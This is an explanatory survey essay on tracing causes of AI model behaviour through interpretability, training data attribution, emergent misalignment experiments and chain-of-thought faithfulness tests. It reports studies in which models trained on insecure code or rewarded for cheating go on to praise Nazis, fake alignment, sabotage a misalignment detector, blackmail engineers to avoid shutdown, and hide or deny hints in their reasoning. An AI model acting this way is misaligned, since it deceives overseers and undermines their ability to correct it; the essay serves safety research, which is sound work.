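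Suppose the preference is 4.0, of which a main head supplies 3.0, a backup 0.2 and the rest of the network 0.8. If a researcher removes the main head and the backup rises to 2.9, the total falls only to 3.7, so the main head seems to matter little. If the researcher also freezes the backup at 0.2, the total falls to 1.0, and the drop of 3.0 is the main head's full contribution. Halpern's definition likewise holds some variables at the values they actually had. This case differs from plain overdetermination because the backup contributed little in the original run.

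The workspace study also used freezing. Across 90 two-step questions, swapping only the part of a concept's representation that the Jacobian lens captures changed the answer as intended 61% of the time. Swapping the remainder, which held most of the variation, worked 28% of the time. This fell to 6% when the researchers froze the part that the lens captures, so most of the remainder's effect had gone through that part.

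Freezing works only if the researcher knows what to freeze, which is hard in a model with thousands of components.

### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Even when researchers find a circuit, others may fit equally well. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough to examine exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Several combinations of simpler logical steps produce XOR, including "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A".

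In one study, researchers tested every possible circuit in a network that computes XOR by deleting the rest of the network and checking whether what remained still computed XOR. They found 85 circuits that did so perfectly. For each circuit, they counted the ways of reading its units as logical steps and found an average of 535.8, or about 45,500 explanations in total. They also started from two candidate algorithms, looked for places in the network that matched them, and found 159 perfect matches.

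The problem grew with the size of the network. As the hidden layers went from two units to five, the median number of explanations found by starting from circuits rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several logical tasks reduced the number, but more than one explanation remained. The final layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones contained 3,209 valid circuits.

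XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from noise, so there are few cases in which an explanation could fail, and richer tasks might rule out more of the candidates. The circuit test also accounts for part of the result, because a circuit that can produce the behaviour alone may not be what produces it in the intact network. The backup heads in GPT-2, for example, could do a job that other heads normally did. Tests that intervene on the intact network are better suited to identifying what produces the behaviour there, but the 159 perfect matches had passed tests of this kind.

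Méloux and colleagues consider whether an explanation needs to be unique. Someone who only wants to predict or control a network can use any explanation that lets them do so reliably. Physicists, for example, use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe different underlying quantities but give identical predictions. For an accident investigator, uniqueness matters only if the explanations lead to different repairs. If one implies retraining and the other implies editing a component, the investigator needs a test to distinguish them. Choosing the smallest circuit isn't enough, because the network may use a circuit with one more unit.

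The circuit that researchers find can also depend on the examples they use. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reviews evidence that paraphrasing the prompts, or swapping in equivalent examples, can produce a substantially different circuit for the same behaviour. The paper proposes stability guarantees as a remedy. Stability would make a circuit more trustworthy, but a method could still return the same wrong circuit every time.

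### When the translation does the work

Causal abstraction tests whether a network responds to interventions as a proposed algorithm would. This seems to be a stronger test, but someone has to map the network's internal values to the algorithm's steps, and a sufficiently flexible mapping can make almost any algorithm match. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, any algorithm that solves a task is a perfect abstraction of any network that solves it.

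The proof mainly assumes that every layer retains enough information to identify the input and that, for any desired output, each layer has some setting that produces it. Under these assumptions, a translation can recover the whole input from a layer, compute the algorithm's output after an intervention, and write back activations that make the network produce that output. The network then appears to follow the algorithm even though the translation did the computing. The proof also assumes that the possible inputs can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, which is true of text, and that the network has enough units to match the algorithm's steps in order.

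Experiments suggest that the problem also occurs in practice. Sutter and colleagues tested language models with 31 million to 410 million weights on sentences like the one about Ana and Tom. With a flexible translation, they reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy even on models with random weights, which had learned nothing. They also found good matches in trained models that couldn't do the task. They trained the translation itself and measured its accuracy on examples not used in that training.

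Restricting the translation to linear functions prevents this. As expected of a good test, the accuracy of a linear translation in the largest model rose with the model's ability to do the task and became nearly perfect only by the end of training. But the restriction is hard to justify, because networks may store some information in non-linear ways that a linear test would miss. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to choose how much flexibility to allow.

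*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) defends the approach and notes that nobody had found a non-linear representation of a causal variable in a pretrained large language model, though some had been found in small networks trained for particular tasks. This makes the linear restriction a reasonable working assumption for language models, but it could still fail in some cases, since researchers who use linear tools are unlikely to find non-linear representations. A simple precaution is to run the same analysis on a network with random weights. If the analysis finds the algorithm there too, its result isn't evidence about the trained network.

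### The cost of searching for a circuit

Even with a good definition of the right circuit, finding it may be impractical. As with the obstacles in the crash search, each extra component doubles the number of possible sets. With only 100 components, a computer testing a billion sets a second would need about 40 trillion years to test them all.

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham proved in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2024) that many natural questions about circuits in simple layered networks, such as which is the smallest circuit that preserves an output, are intractable in the worst case, unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false. Several remain intractable even if an approximate answer will do.

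A researcher who doesn't need the smallest circuit can easily find one that preserves the output and contains at least one component it can't do without. The researcher lists the components in any order and looks for a point where deleting the next component, along with all those before it, changes the output. Halving the search range each time takes about 10 tests for 1,000 components. The resulting circuit may contain many irrelevant components, but the researcher has found one that matters when the earlier components are deleted.

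Some real networks may be easier to analyse than the worst case because training gives them regular structure that a search can exploit, as it did in the modular-addition network. But the worst-case results mean that practical methods for large models rely on shortcuts, usually scoring components one at a time. These shortcuts are most likely to fail where components can substitute for each other or matter only in combination.

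### Should anyone try to reverse-engineer a large model?

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued that researchers in the field are pursuing the wrong goal. They see a large model as a complex system, like the weather or a brain, whose behaviour arises from many interacting parts. Like Lillicrap and Kording, they doubt that anyone can compress such a model, which may fill a terabyte, into a short explanation. They also think that years of work have produced little practical benefit. They would rather work from the top down, studying and controlling the broad patterns of activity that represent concepts such as honesty, much as meteorologists study storms without tracking every molecule.

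Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had made the opposite case a few weeks earlier in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He argued that people can't safely rely on very powerful systems while knowing so little about how they work, and that ordinary tests might not reveal that a model had learned to deceive. By 2027, he wanted something like a brain scan that could reliably detect most of a model's problems. He also said that opaque models can't be used for some purposes because the law requires explanations for decisions such as mortgage approvals.

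Amodei shows that such a tool would be valuable, but Hendrycks and Hiscott could agree and still deny that anyone can build it. Their doubts are also about understanding the whole model, which isn't necessary to learn that Sonnet 4.5 used "spider" as an intermediate step in answering "8". However, the method's swaps succeed on 70% of simple two-step questions, so it is still far from a scan that reliably finds most problems.

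Research from 2026 offers some support to both sides. *The Discrete-Log Clock* supports the view that apparent complexity may come from using the wrong tools, though only for a very small network. The workspace study found that a small part of a model's activity carries much of the causal effect on certain kinds of reasoning, which is encouraging for those hoping for short explanations. But the Jacobian lens is used to find concepts rather than to trace individual units and connections, so it is closer to the top-down research that Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend than to full reverse engineering.

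In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team, led by Neel Nanda, reported disappointing results with sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to split activations into many features, only a few of them active at once. The team had tried to use these features to detect harmful requests, but a simple linear probe worked better, particularly on kinds of requests missing from its training data. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published that December, the team turned away from complete reverse engineering. It proposed choosing problems that matter for safety, trying the simplest method first, and measuring success on tasks with a checkable result.

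This standard avoids some of the trouble with non-unique explanations, because a method that reliably detects harmful requests is useful even if its account of the model isn't the only possible one. But a method can detect these requests without identifying what caused the model's behavior, so an engineer who needs to repair the model, or an investigator who needs to explain what it did, still has to intervene on the model.

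Gurnee and colleagues give an example that meets both demands. They trained Haiku 4.5 to write ethical reflections when someone interrupted its work to ask for them. They then tested it without interruptions, on tasks where an earlier turn had faked a software bug and the model had to report on progress. Its average dishonesty score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.25 to 0.07. When they removed the internal directions for words such as "honestly" and "truth" that had become more active after the training, the score rose back to 0.22. Removing the same directions from the untrained model left its score at 0.25. On a second test, with hidden instructions to deceive users, removing such directions undid only part of the improvement, so the researchers had not identified all of its causes.

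## Can a behaviour be traced to the training that produced it?

Gurnee and colleagues knew what had made Haiku 4.5 more honest because they had designed the extra training. An investigator usually starts from the behaviour and has to search for its source in billions of training examples or in the rules that scored the model's attempts. The ideal test is to retrain the model without the suspected data or reward, keep everything else the same, and see whether the behaviour disappears.

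Hardly anyone can retrain a large model once for each training example, leaving out a different example each time. *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025) uses WikiText-103, a standard collection of Wikipedia text, divided into 232,585 sequences. Leaving out each sequence in turn would take as many training runs, and the collection is tiny by current standards.

Random variation between training runs means that even more runs are needed. Suppose a model gives harmful answers 45% of the time, and this rate varies between random seeds with a standard deviation of 5 points. If removing some data lowers the average rate by 5 points, a researcher needs about eight runs with the data and eight without for the expected difference to be twice its standard error. If the effect is 0.1 points, the researcher needs about 20,000 of each. Removing one example among millions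 may well have an even smaller effect.

Researchers therefore either estimate what retraining would show, or run the real experiment on a smaller model or a short final stage of training.

### Predicting the effect of removing one example

Training data attribution estimates how an output would change if given training examples were removed or reweighted. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted a technique from 1970s statistics to do this without retraining. If a model has n training examples, the predicted effect of removing one is

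change in weights ≈ (1/n) × H⁻¹g

Here g is the slope of the removed example's loss, and H is the curvature of the average loss over all the examples. With a single weight, H⁻¹g is g divided by H. With many weights, g is a list of slopes, one for each weight, and H is a table of how each slope of the average loss changes as each weight changes. An example has a large influence on the weights if its loss is steep in a direction where the average loss curves little. Multiplying the change in weights by the slopes of the loss on a test input gives the predicted change in that loss.

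The formula is easy to check on a model with one weight, w, which predicts the same number for everything. Let the examples be 1, 2, 3 and 10, and let the loss on an example x be (w − x)²/2. The best w is the mean, 4. The curvature of the loss is 1, and its slope for the example 10 is 4 − 10 = −6. The formula gives a change in w of (1/4) × (−6) = −1.5 when that example is removed, which would lower w to 2.5. The actual best w without it is the mean of 1, 2 and 3, which is 2.

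The prediction falls short because the formula uses the curvature from all four examples. Removing one leaves three quarters of that curvature, and dividing the predicted −1.5 by 3/4 gives the exact change, −2.0. With a million examples, this error would be about one millionth of the change, and in a large network the serious errors have other causes.

### Do the predictions match retraining?

For logistic regression on images of handwritten digits, Koh and Liang found that the predicted changes closely matched those from actual retraining. They also tried a neural network with only 2,616 weights, small enough to retrain repeatedly. They removed each of the 100 most influential examples in turn and continued training from the existing weights rather than restarting from random ones. The correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.86.

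They also showed how an investigator might use the method. They took hospital records in which 3 of 24 young children had been readmitted after treatment, and deleted 20 of the children who had not, so that three of the remaining four had been readmitted. A model trained on the altered records made wrong predictions for many children. For one such error, the influence scores of those four children were each 30 to 40 times as large as the next patient's. Inspecting the model's weights would not have identified the cause, because 14 of its 127 features had larger weights than the feature marking a patient as a child.

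The predictions were less accurate in later tests on neural networks. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, compared predictions with retraining by rank correlation, which is 1 if both put the examples in the same order. For a small network that classified iris flowers, the correlation was 0.97 with a penalty on large weights during training and 0.508 without one. Widening a network from 8 units to 50 reduced the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers also reduced it. On ImageNet, the retraining results were too noisy to be a reliable check on the predictions.

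Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, traced the mismatch to five sources. Three of them dominated:

- A network retrained from scratch may settle on a quite different solution, whereas the formula describes a small move away from the present one.
- Researchers usually add a term to H to make the calculation possible, and this term also holds the weights near their present values.
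- Training usually stops before the loss reaches its minimum, so some of the change after retraining comes from the extra training rather than from the missing example.

The other two sources, the straight-line approximation and errors in solving the equations, were at least ten times smaller for most networks. Bae and colleagues concluded that influence functions accurately estimate a different quantity, which is how much the trained network would change if one example were removed while the network's other predictions were kept much as they were.

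That is good enough for finding mislabelled examples, which is often all an engineer wants. But it doesn't satisfy the but-for test. A network that had never seen the example might have learned the same behaviour from other data, and a small adjustment to the finished network can't show whether it would have.

### From single examples to whole data sets

In 2023, Roger Grosse and colleagues used EK-FAC, a faster approximation of H, to apply influence functions to language models with up to 52 billion weights. For the larger models, the most influential training passages tended to share the output's meaning rather than its wording. Grosse and colleagues could not check those influence scores directly, because retraining a model of that size for every passage was infeasible.

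In a 2022 method called datamodels, researchers train many networks on random subsets of the data, then fit a score to each example so that the sum of the scores in a subset predicts the output of a network trained on it. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) describes both datamodels and TRAK, an estimator that approximates the scores with far fewer training runs.

The usual test of such methods is the linear datamodeling score, which came from the TRAK paper. It has four steps:

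1. Draw random subsets of the training data, all the same size.
2. Train a network on each subset, ideally several times with different seeds, and record its average output for the input in question.
3. For each subset, add up the attribution scores of its examples.
4. Calculate the rank correlation between these totals and the recorded outputs.

If the totals rank four subsets A, B, C, D and the retrained networks rank them A, C, B, D, the score is 0.8. Noise in training lowers the score even when the attributions are right, so *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) derives a correction for the noise. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) warns that noise also makes leave-one-out retraining a poor target. A method that agrees better with leave-one-out results isn't necessarily better at retrieving the documents that mattered.

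Adding up scores also fails when examples can replace each other. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) gives an example with four groups of training data, where a behaviour appears only if the model sees group 1 or 2 and also group 3 or 4. Removing any one group changes nothing, so a leave-one-out test finds no cause. Giving each group a score and adding the scores doesn't work either. Training on groups 1 and 3, or on 2 and 4, produces the behaviour, while training on 1 and 2, or on 3 and 4, does not. Each of these two pairs of subsets contains all four groups once, so both pairs have the same total score, and no choice of scores can rank both subsets that produce the behaviour above both that don't.

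Newer methods mostly change how researchers obtain the scores. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) avoids calculating the Hessian. *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization* (2025) trains a separate model on the results of real retraining to predict which of two subsets would have the larger effect. The standard test is still to retrain the model, so these methods are hardest to check on the largest models.

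### Insecure code and broad misbehaviour

Researchers get much better causal evidence when they choose the training data themselves and compare the results. The best-known case is emergent misalignment, which Jan Betley and colleagues reported in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained the finished model further) on a small data set of 6,000 requests for programming help, each with an answer that contained a security flaw and no warning. The resulting model also misbehaved on subjects unrelated to code. It praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice.

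*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the two control models. One was trained on secure answers to the same requests. The other was trained on the same insecure answers, but the users had asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. Neither became broadly misaligned in the original tests, so the insecure answers were not enough by themselves, and the request also made a difference. Betley and colleagues suggested that insecure code need not imply bad intentions when the user has asked for it.

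The rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the original study found a rate of 20% on eight questions selected afterwards because they showed interesting behaviour, and 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. The lower figure is a better guide to how common the behaviour was.

Dubiński and colleagues repeated the second control with GPT-4.1, a later model, and again found almost no misalignment on ordinary questions. But when they presented the questions as preparation for a class, as in the training data, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned. Models trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers to either kind of question. In GPT-4o the effect was almost absent, at 0.3%.

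The same problem appeared when researchers diluted the insecure code with ordinary helpful conversation. GPT-4o trained on a mixture that was 90% insecure code gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time, but the rate was 25.0% when it was instructed to format its answers as Python code. If a behaviour no longer appears on the test questions in a retraining experiment, it may therefore only have become harder to trigger.

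Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o and then tested 12 models whose weights are public, comparing each with a copy trained on secure code. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, both with more than 200 billion weights, showed the effect with both random seeds. Three others showed it with only one seed, so a researcher who trained each of those models once could have found the effect or missed it, depending on the seed.

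Schreiber and Goldstein also saved copies of the models during fine-tuning. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93.3% of the insecure coding task after 8 of 40 steps but showed no measurable misalignment until later. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping early avoided the misalignment and kept at least 90% of what the model had learned. They therefore call emergent misalignment an avoidable result of training for too long. The extra steps seem to be a but-for cause, but so is the insecure code, since equally long training on secure code didn't have the same effect. Early stopping may also hide some of the problem, because under hostile prompts the early-stopped Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained one.

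### Looking for the examples responsible

Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, used influence functions to estimate which examples cause emergent misalignment, and checked the estimates by retraining. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B, an open model with 7 billion weights, on 5,900 examples of bad career advice. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers to about 45% of the test questions. For each change to the data, they trained 12 models, using four sets of starting values and three orders of the examples.

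| Data removed before retraining | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| A random 20% | barely changed |
| The 20% with the most influence | about 40% |
| The 20% with the least influence | almost 55% |

The scores contain causal information, since removing equal amounts of data had opposite effects depending on how the data scored. A harmfulness classifier did worse. Removing the examples it rated most harmful made no significant difference.

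Even so, no small group of examples was responsible. Removing the most influential fifth of the data left most of the misalignment in place, and training on a random 5% produced about as much misalignment as training on the full set. The misalignment was heavily overdetermined, so retraining without a suspicious batch might change nothing even if that batch was harmful.

Paulo and colleagues also repeated the analysis on ten models from the Qwen and Llama families, with 1 billion to 14 billion weights. All ten became misaligned, so the size threshold that Schreiber and Goldstein found for insecure code doesn't hold for bad advice. The most influential examples differed between models. Scores from one model helped to filter the data for another, but not as well as the second model's own scores. *Small-to-Large Generalization* claims that data influences models consistently across scale. That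 may be true of many ordinary outputs, but these results suggest that a smaller model is an imperfect substitute for a large one when investigating misalignment.

### A villain the model already knew

Training a model on bad code or bad career advice can make it praise Nazis. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), a study from OpenAI, looked for an explanation inside GPT-4o. It first showed that training on incorrect advice about health, law, cars and several other subjects also produced this effect, while training on correct advice about the same subjects did not.

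Wang and colleagues also produced misalignment with reinforcement learning, using a grading program that rewarded o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, for inaccurate answers. The model became increasingly misaligned as training went on. In the earlier experiments, another model had written the bad answers after being told to make mistakes, so the text might have contained traces of a malicious character. A reward is only a number and can't convey much of that detail. The researchers took this as a sign that the fine-tuning draws on something the model already represents.

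To find it, they used a sparse autoencoder to split the model's activations into 2.1 million features, and compared the features before and after fine-tuning. The feature that controlled misalignment most strongly was active on text by morally dubious characters, so they called it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding its direction to the original GPT-4o's activations made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from the misaligned models' activations suppressed the misalignment. The researchers suggest that a model learns many characters from its original training text, and that fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens the villainous ones because they make bad answers more likely.

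The two interventions show that the feature can produce and suppress misalignment. They don't quite show that fine-tuning works through it, since a strong enough push on one feature might override other influences on the model's behaviour. Blocking the suspected features during fine-tuning tests this more directly. Schreiber and Goldstein report that a method of this kind reduced emergent misalignment about tenfold in the two models its inventors tested. That supports the persona explanation but leaves some of the effect unexplained. Wang and colleagues found that no single feature matched the full pattern of any misaligned model's behaviour. The toxic persona feature, for instance, increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors.

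The origin of these features is less certain. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) traced similar features in four open models to web documents about villains and domination. Fine-tuning a model on such documents didn't make it misaligned, which suggests that they aren't enough to cause the effect. Fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same material did cause misalignment. Either the question-and-answer format or the artificial phrasing seems to matter, but the experiment couldn't separate them. It also couldn't show what would have happened if the original training had left the documents out.

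Other explanations have not been ruled out. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) summarises two. In one, a broadly misaligned solution fits the fine-tuning data better and is more stable than one confined to the narrow task. In the other, harmful features become active because they overlap, through superposition, with the features that fine-tuning strengthens. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) report in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's activations on the test questions before fine-tuning can predict how misaligned its answers will be afterwards. All of these could be true alongside the persona explanation, and they all imply that the earlier training matters as well as the fine-tuning data.

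### When cheating spreads

Developers reward models for passing programming tests, and models sometimes find ways to cheat, such as ending the program before the tests run. This is called reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way the designers did not intend. In November 2025, Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a study of whether learning to cheat has wider effects. According to IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*, the training used real coding environments from the development of Claude.

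The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* describes the experiment. Researchers gave a model hints about how to manipulate rewards, then trained it in environments where it could use them. It learned to cheat, as they expected, but it also developed behaviours that had not been part of its training. It considered harmful goals, pretended to be aligned and cooperated with imaginary criminals. When the researchers asked it to help write code for the safety study itself, it produced a weakened tool for detecting misalignment.

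Anthropic then tried to prevent the effect. After reinforcement learning from human feedback, where people's ratings supply the score, the model behaved well in conversation but remained misaligned when programming. Blocking every way to cheat is difficult, so the researchers changed the instructions that the model saw during training. Instructions that presented cheating as acceptable greatly reduced the misalignment, while strict warnings against cheating made it much worse.

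Both kinds of instruction mentioned cheating, but they had opposite effects. As with the request for insecure code in a class, what spread seems to depend on whether the model's behaviour was permitted, as well as on the behaviour itself. Anthropic interprets this to mean that a model with permission to cheat doesn't learn to associate cheating with lying and sabotage.

This technique is called inoculation prompting. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) also tested it on insecure code, where Schreiber and Goldstein say it reduced misaligned answers from about 20% to 3% in GPT-4.1-mini. But the technique has limits. Dubiński and colleagues found that the training instruction could later trigger misaligned answers. In one experiment, they trained GPT-4.1 to give false answers to trivia questions under an instruction that asked for them. When the same instruction appeared in later tests on other subjects,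 21.6% of the model's answers were misaligned if another model had written the training answers, and 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them itself. Training a model on its own answers is closer to reinforcement learning, so the problem may be smaller in Anthropic's setting, though the experiment didn't use reinforcement learning.

The permission may also have to be present while the model learns to cheat. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tried teaching a model the same idea beforehand, using about 56,000 artificial documents that described reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model then practised on 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests, while a control model practised on a version of the problems without the loopholes. The documents did not prevent the misalignment.

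Wang and colleagues at OpenAI got a narrower result from a similar experiment. They trained a model to cheat on real coding problems. It showed more deception and more sabotage of oversight, but scored 0% on their main test of misalignment. The two companies used different models, training and tests, so the results don't conflict, but they make it hard to predict what another developer would find.

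### From a purpose-built model to a deployed one

These experiments show that certain kinds of training can cause broad misbehaviour, and that small changes to the training can increase or reduce it. These findings are general causal claims about the models that researchers tested. An investigator needs to establish what caused a particular behaviour in one deployed model, which is difficult to infer from the general findings for several reasons.

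Most of the experiments used thousands of bad examples in a row at the end of training, where their effect is easiest to see. Wang and colleagues found that misalignment appeared when about 25% of the health advice examples or about 75% of the code examples were wrong. Fine-tuning on text written by people caused broad misalignment only when the model had also become slightly incoherent or was slightly misaligned to begin with. Commercial training sets are far more varied, which probably makes open misalignment less likely. This variety may not prevent hidden misalignment, since Dubiński and colleagues could still trigger misalignment in models whose fine-tuning data contained only 5% insecure code.

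Anthropic's study is the closest to commercial practice because it used real coding environments. Its results are good evidence about what happens once a model learns to cheat in such environments. They are much weaker evidence about how often an ordinary model would learn to cheat, because the researchers had given this model hints about cheating.

Wang and colleagues point out that the misbehaviour they studied was already known and easy to reproduce, and that it appeared after a brief stage of training, so they could compare the model before and after that stage. Developers who investigate real faults have to consider many stages that changed several things at once. OpenAI carried out such investigations after it withdrew an overly flattering version of GPT-4o in 2025 and when it reviewed its own training runs in 2026.

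A developer that saved copies of its model during training can narrow the search for a fault's cause. If the fault is absent before a given stage and present after it, the developer can repeat just that stage from the copy saved before it, with and without the suspected data or reward, using several seeds. This intervenes on the deployed model's own training, so the result doesn't depend on whether a small model is a good substitute. Repeating one stage takes much less computing than starting again, but it can't test causes in earlier training, such as the documents from which the model learned about villains. If those documents and the later stage were both necessary, the test will identify only the later stage.

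Normally only the developer has the saved copies of the model, the data and the reward programs, and even the developer may not know where to start. For example, Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes took harmful actions in tests with fictional scenarios, such as blackmailing engineers to avoid being shut down. Anthropic says the cause was not clear at first.

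## Is a model's own account of its reasoning evidence of cause?

People looking for the cause of a model's bad behaviour usually start with its chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning it writes before its answer. There is plenty of this text, it can be read without special tools, and the model wrote it at the time rather than in answer to later questions. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, read such transcripts when it investigated the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face. The transcripts can be very explicit about misbehaviour. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) reports that models that cheat in training often write something like "Let's hack" in their reasoning.

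To use a model's written reasoning as evidence of cause, an investigator needs to know whether it influenced the answer and whether it states what influenced the answer. Either can be true without the other. Suppose a language model refuses a loan after writing three sentences about the applicant's debt, but would have approved her with a different postcode. The postcode may have determined the refusal before the model wrote anything, so the sentences had no influence. Or the postcode may have led the model to write harshly about her debt, and those sentences then led to the refusal. In that case the reasoning influenced the answer but still left out the postcode.

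### Cutting and altering the text

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested whether a model's written reasoning affects its answer. They gave a model with 175 billion weights eight sets of multiple-choice questions, cut its reasoning short or inserted a mistake, and checked whether the answer changed. One question said that 30% of a population owned a television and that 24% of those people owned at least four. The model multiplied 0.24 by 0.3 and correctly chose 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in its reasoning, it calculated 6%, which wasn't among the choices, and picked 4.67%.

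The written reasoning changed the model's answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions, but more than 60% of the time on algebra problems. The model needed the reasoning less for science. Without it, the model got 96% of the easiest science questions right, but only 28% of the algebra problems. Larger models also tended to depend less on the reasoning. On seven of the eight tasks, a model with 13 billion weights changed its answer after reasoning more often than the 175-billion-weight model did.

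Lanham and colleagues also tested whether the written reasoning helped for some reason other than its meaning. Replacing it with dots gave the model the same extra computation but didn't improve accuracy over answering without reasoning. Rewording it hardly changed accuracy, so the specific wording probably didn't encode other useful information.

If the answer stays the same when the text is removed, the text may still have influenced the original answer, because the model may be able to reach that answer either way. This would be another case of overdetermination. If the answer changes, the text mattered, but it may omit other causes. Lanham and colleagues acknowledged that they had no independent way of knowing the model's real reasoning.

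### Planting a reason and looking for it

Researchers can get round that problem by supplying one of the reasons themselves. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues biased prompts towards a particular answer, for example by attributing it to an expert or by arranging the answers to the example questions in a pattern. According to the summary in *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), the bias systematically shifted the models' answers, but their reasoning never mentioned it.

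Anthropic ran a similar test in 2025 on reasoning models, which developers train with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. If a model switches to the hinted answer when researchers add a hint, the hint is probably a but-for cause of the new answer, so the reasoning should mention it. By Young's account, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Accounts that omitted the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it. Models that learned to exploit hints for reward during reinforcement learning mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) notes that some reasoning models have denied seeing a hint they had used.

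Young repeated the test on 12 models with public weights, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. In 10,276 cases, a model switched to the hinted answer. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of these cases, depending on the model. Models acknowledged the hint 79.4% of the time when it came from a supposedly stolen answer key, but only 35.5% of the time when the hint was that they had given the same answer before.

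These percentages depend heavily on the test. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% on Young's test, almost double Anthropic's figure, perhaps because Young's hints were more explicit and the scoring more generous. Young also scored the same transcripts in two ways. For hints attributed to a professor, counting any text with a phrase such as "the professor said" gave 97.3%, while checking whether the reasoning depended on the hint gave 53.9%.

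An investigator should also get the reasoning text, not just the reply the user saw. In a rougher keyword count, Young found references to the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers.

### Incomplete or false?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that hint tests treat an incomplete account as a false one. No short text can list everything that affected an output, so an account may omit the hint and still describe the rest of the reasoning correctly. In their hint tests on three small models, at least 80% of the accounts failed, but many of those passed other tests. For one model and one kind of hint, replacing the account with three dots changed 60% of the answers, so the account affected those answers.

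They also used causal mediation analysis to separate the part of a hint's effect that passes through the reasoning text from the part that doesn't. Texts that never mentioned the hint could still carry some of its influence, as with the harsh sentences about the applicant's debt.

Sampling more accounts sometimes produced one that mentioned the hint. When the hint was attributed to a professor, one model mentioned it at least once in 16 attempts with a probability close to 90%, while the other two stayed below 50%. Extra attempts hardly helped when the hint was in metadata or marked with black squares.

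This is good evidence that reasoning text can affect a model's decision. It is less useful to an investigator, because an account that leaves out the postcode doesn't explain why this applicant was refused, even if the sentences about debt contributed a lot. New samples may reveal the missing factor, but the investigator would still need to test it, because the model didn't write those samples when it refused this applicant.

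### Asking the model afterwards

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59, and then to explain how it had got 95. It described the method that schools teach, which is to add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. An attribution graph instead showed two internal routes. One estimated that the sum was near 92, and the other computed that it ended in 5 because the two numbers ended in 6 and 9, which together gave 95.

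Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learns to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learns to add by a different process. Its explanation therefore describes how people add. Anyone who tried to predict its mistakes from that explanation would look for forgotten carries and might miss errors in the estimate.

But self-reports can sometimes be accurate. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) requires a report to be correct and to depend on the internal state it describes, so that a different state would have produced a different report. Lindsey inserted the internal pattern for a concept, such as "dust", into a model's activations and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best performers, reported an injected thought and named the concept about 20% of the time under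 the best settings. It never reported one when nothing had been inserted.

In this set-up, a positive report was good evidence that a concept had been inserted, but a denial was only weak evidence that none had been. In one trial where the inserted concept was "ocean", the model denied noticing anything and added that the ocean remained calm. Lindsey warns that the model may have invented other details in its successful reports, such as how the inserted thought felt.

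In another of Lindsey's experiments, the researchers wrote the out-of-place word "bread" into the model's reply, and the model then called it an accident. When they also inserted the pattern for "bread" into its activations from before the reply, the model accepted the word as intentional. Its report depended on its earlier internal state, as a genuine report should, but it claimed to have intended a word that the researchers had chosen.

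### When a model has to write its steps down

Reasoning text is more informative when a task is too hard to do without it. Korbak and colleagues explain that this is because information in a transformer moves from earlier layers to later ones, and can get back to the earlier layers only through the words the model writes.

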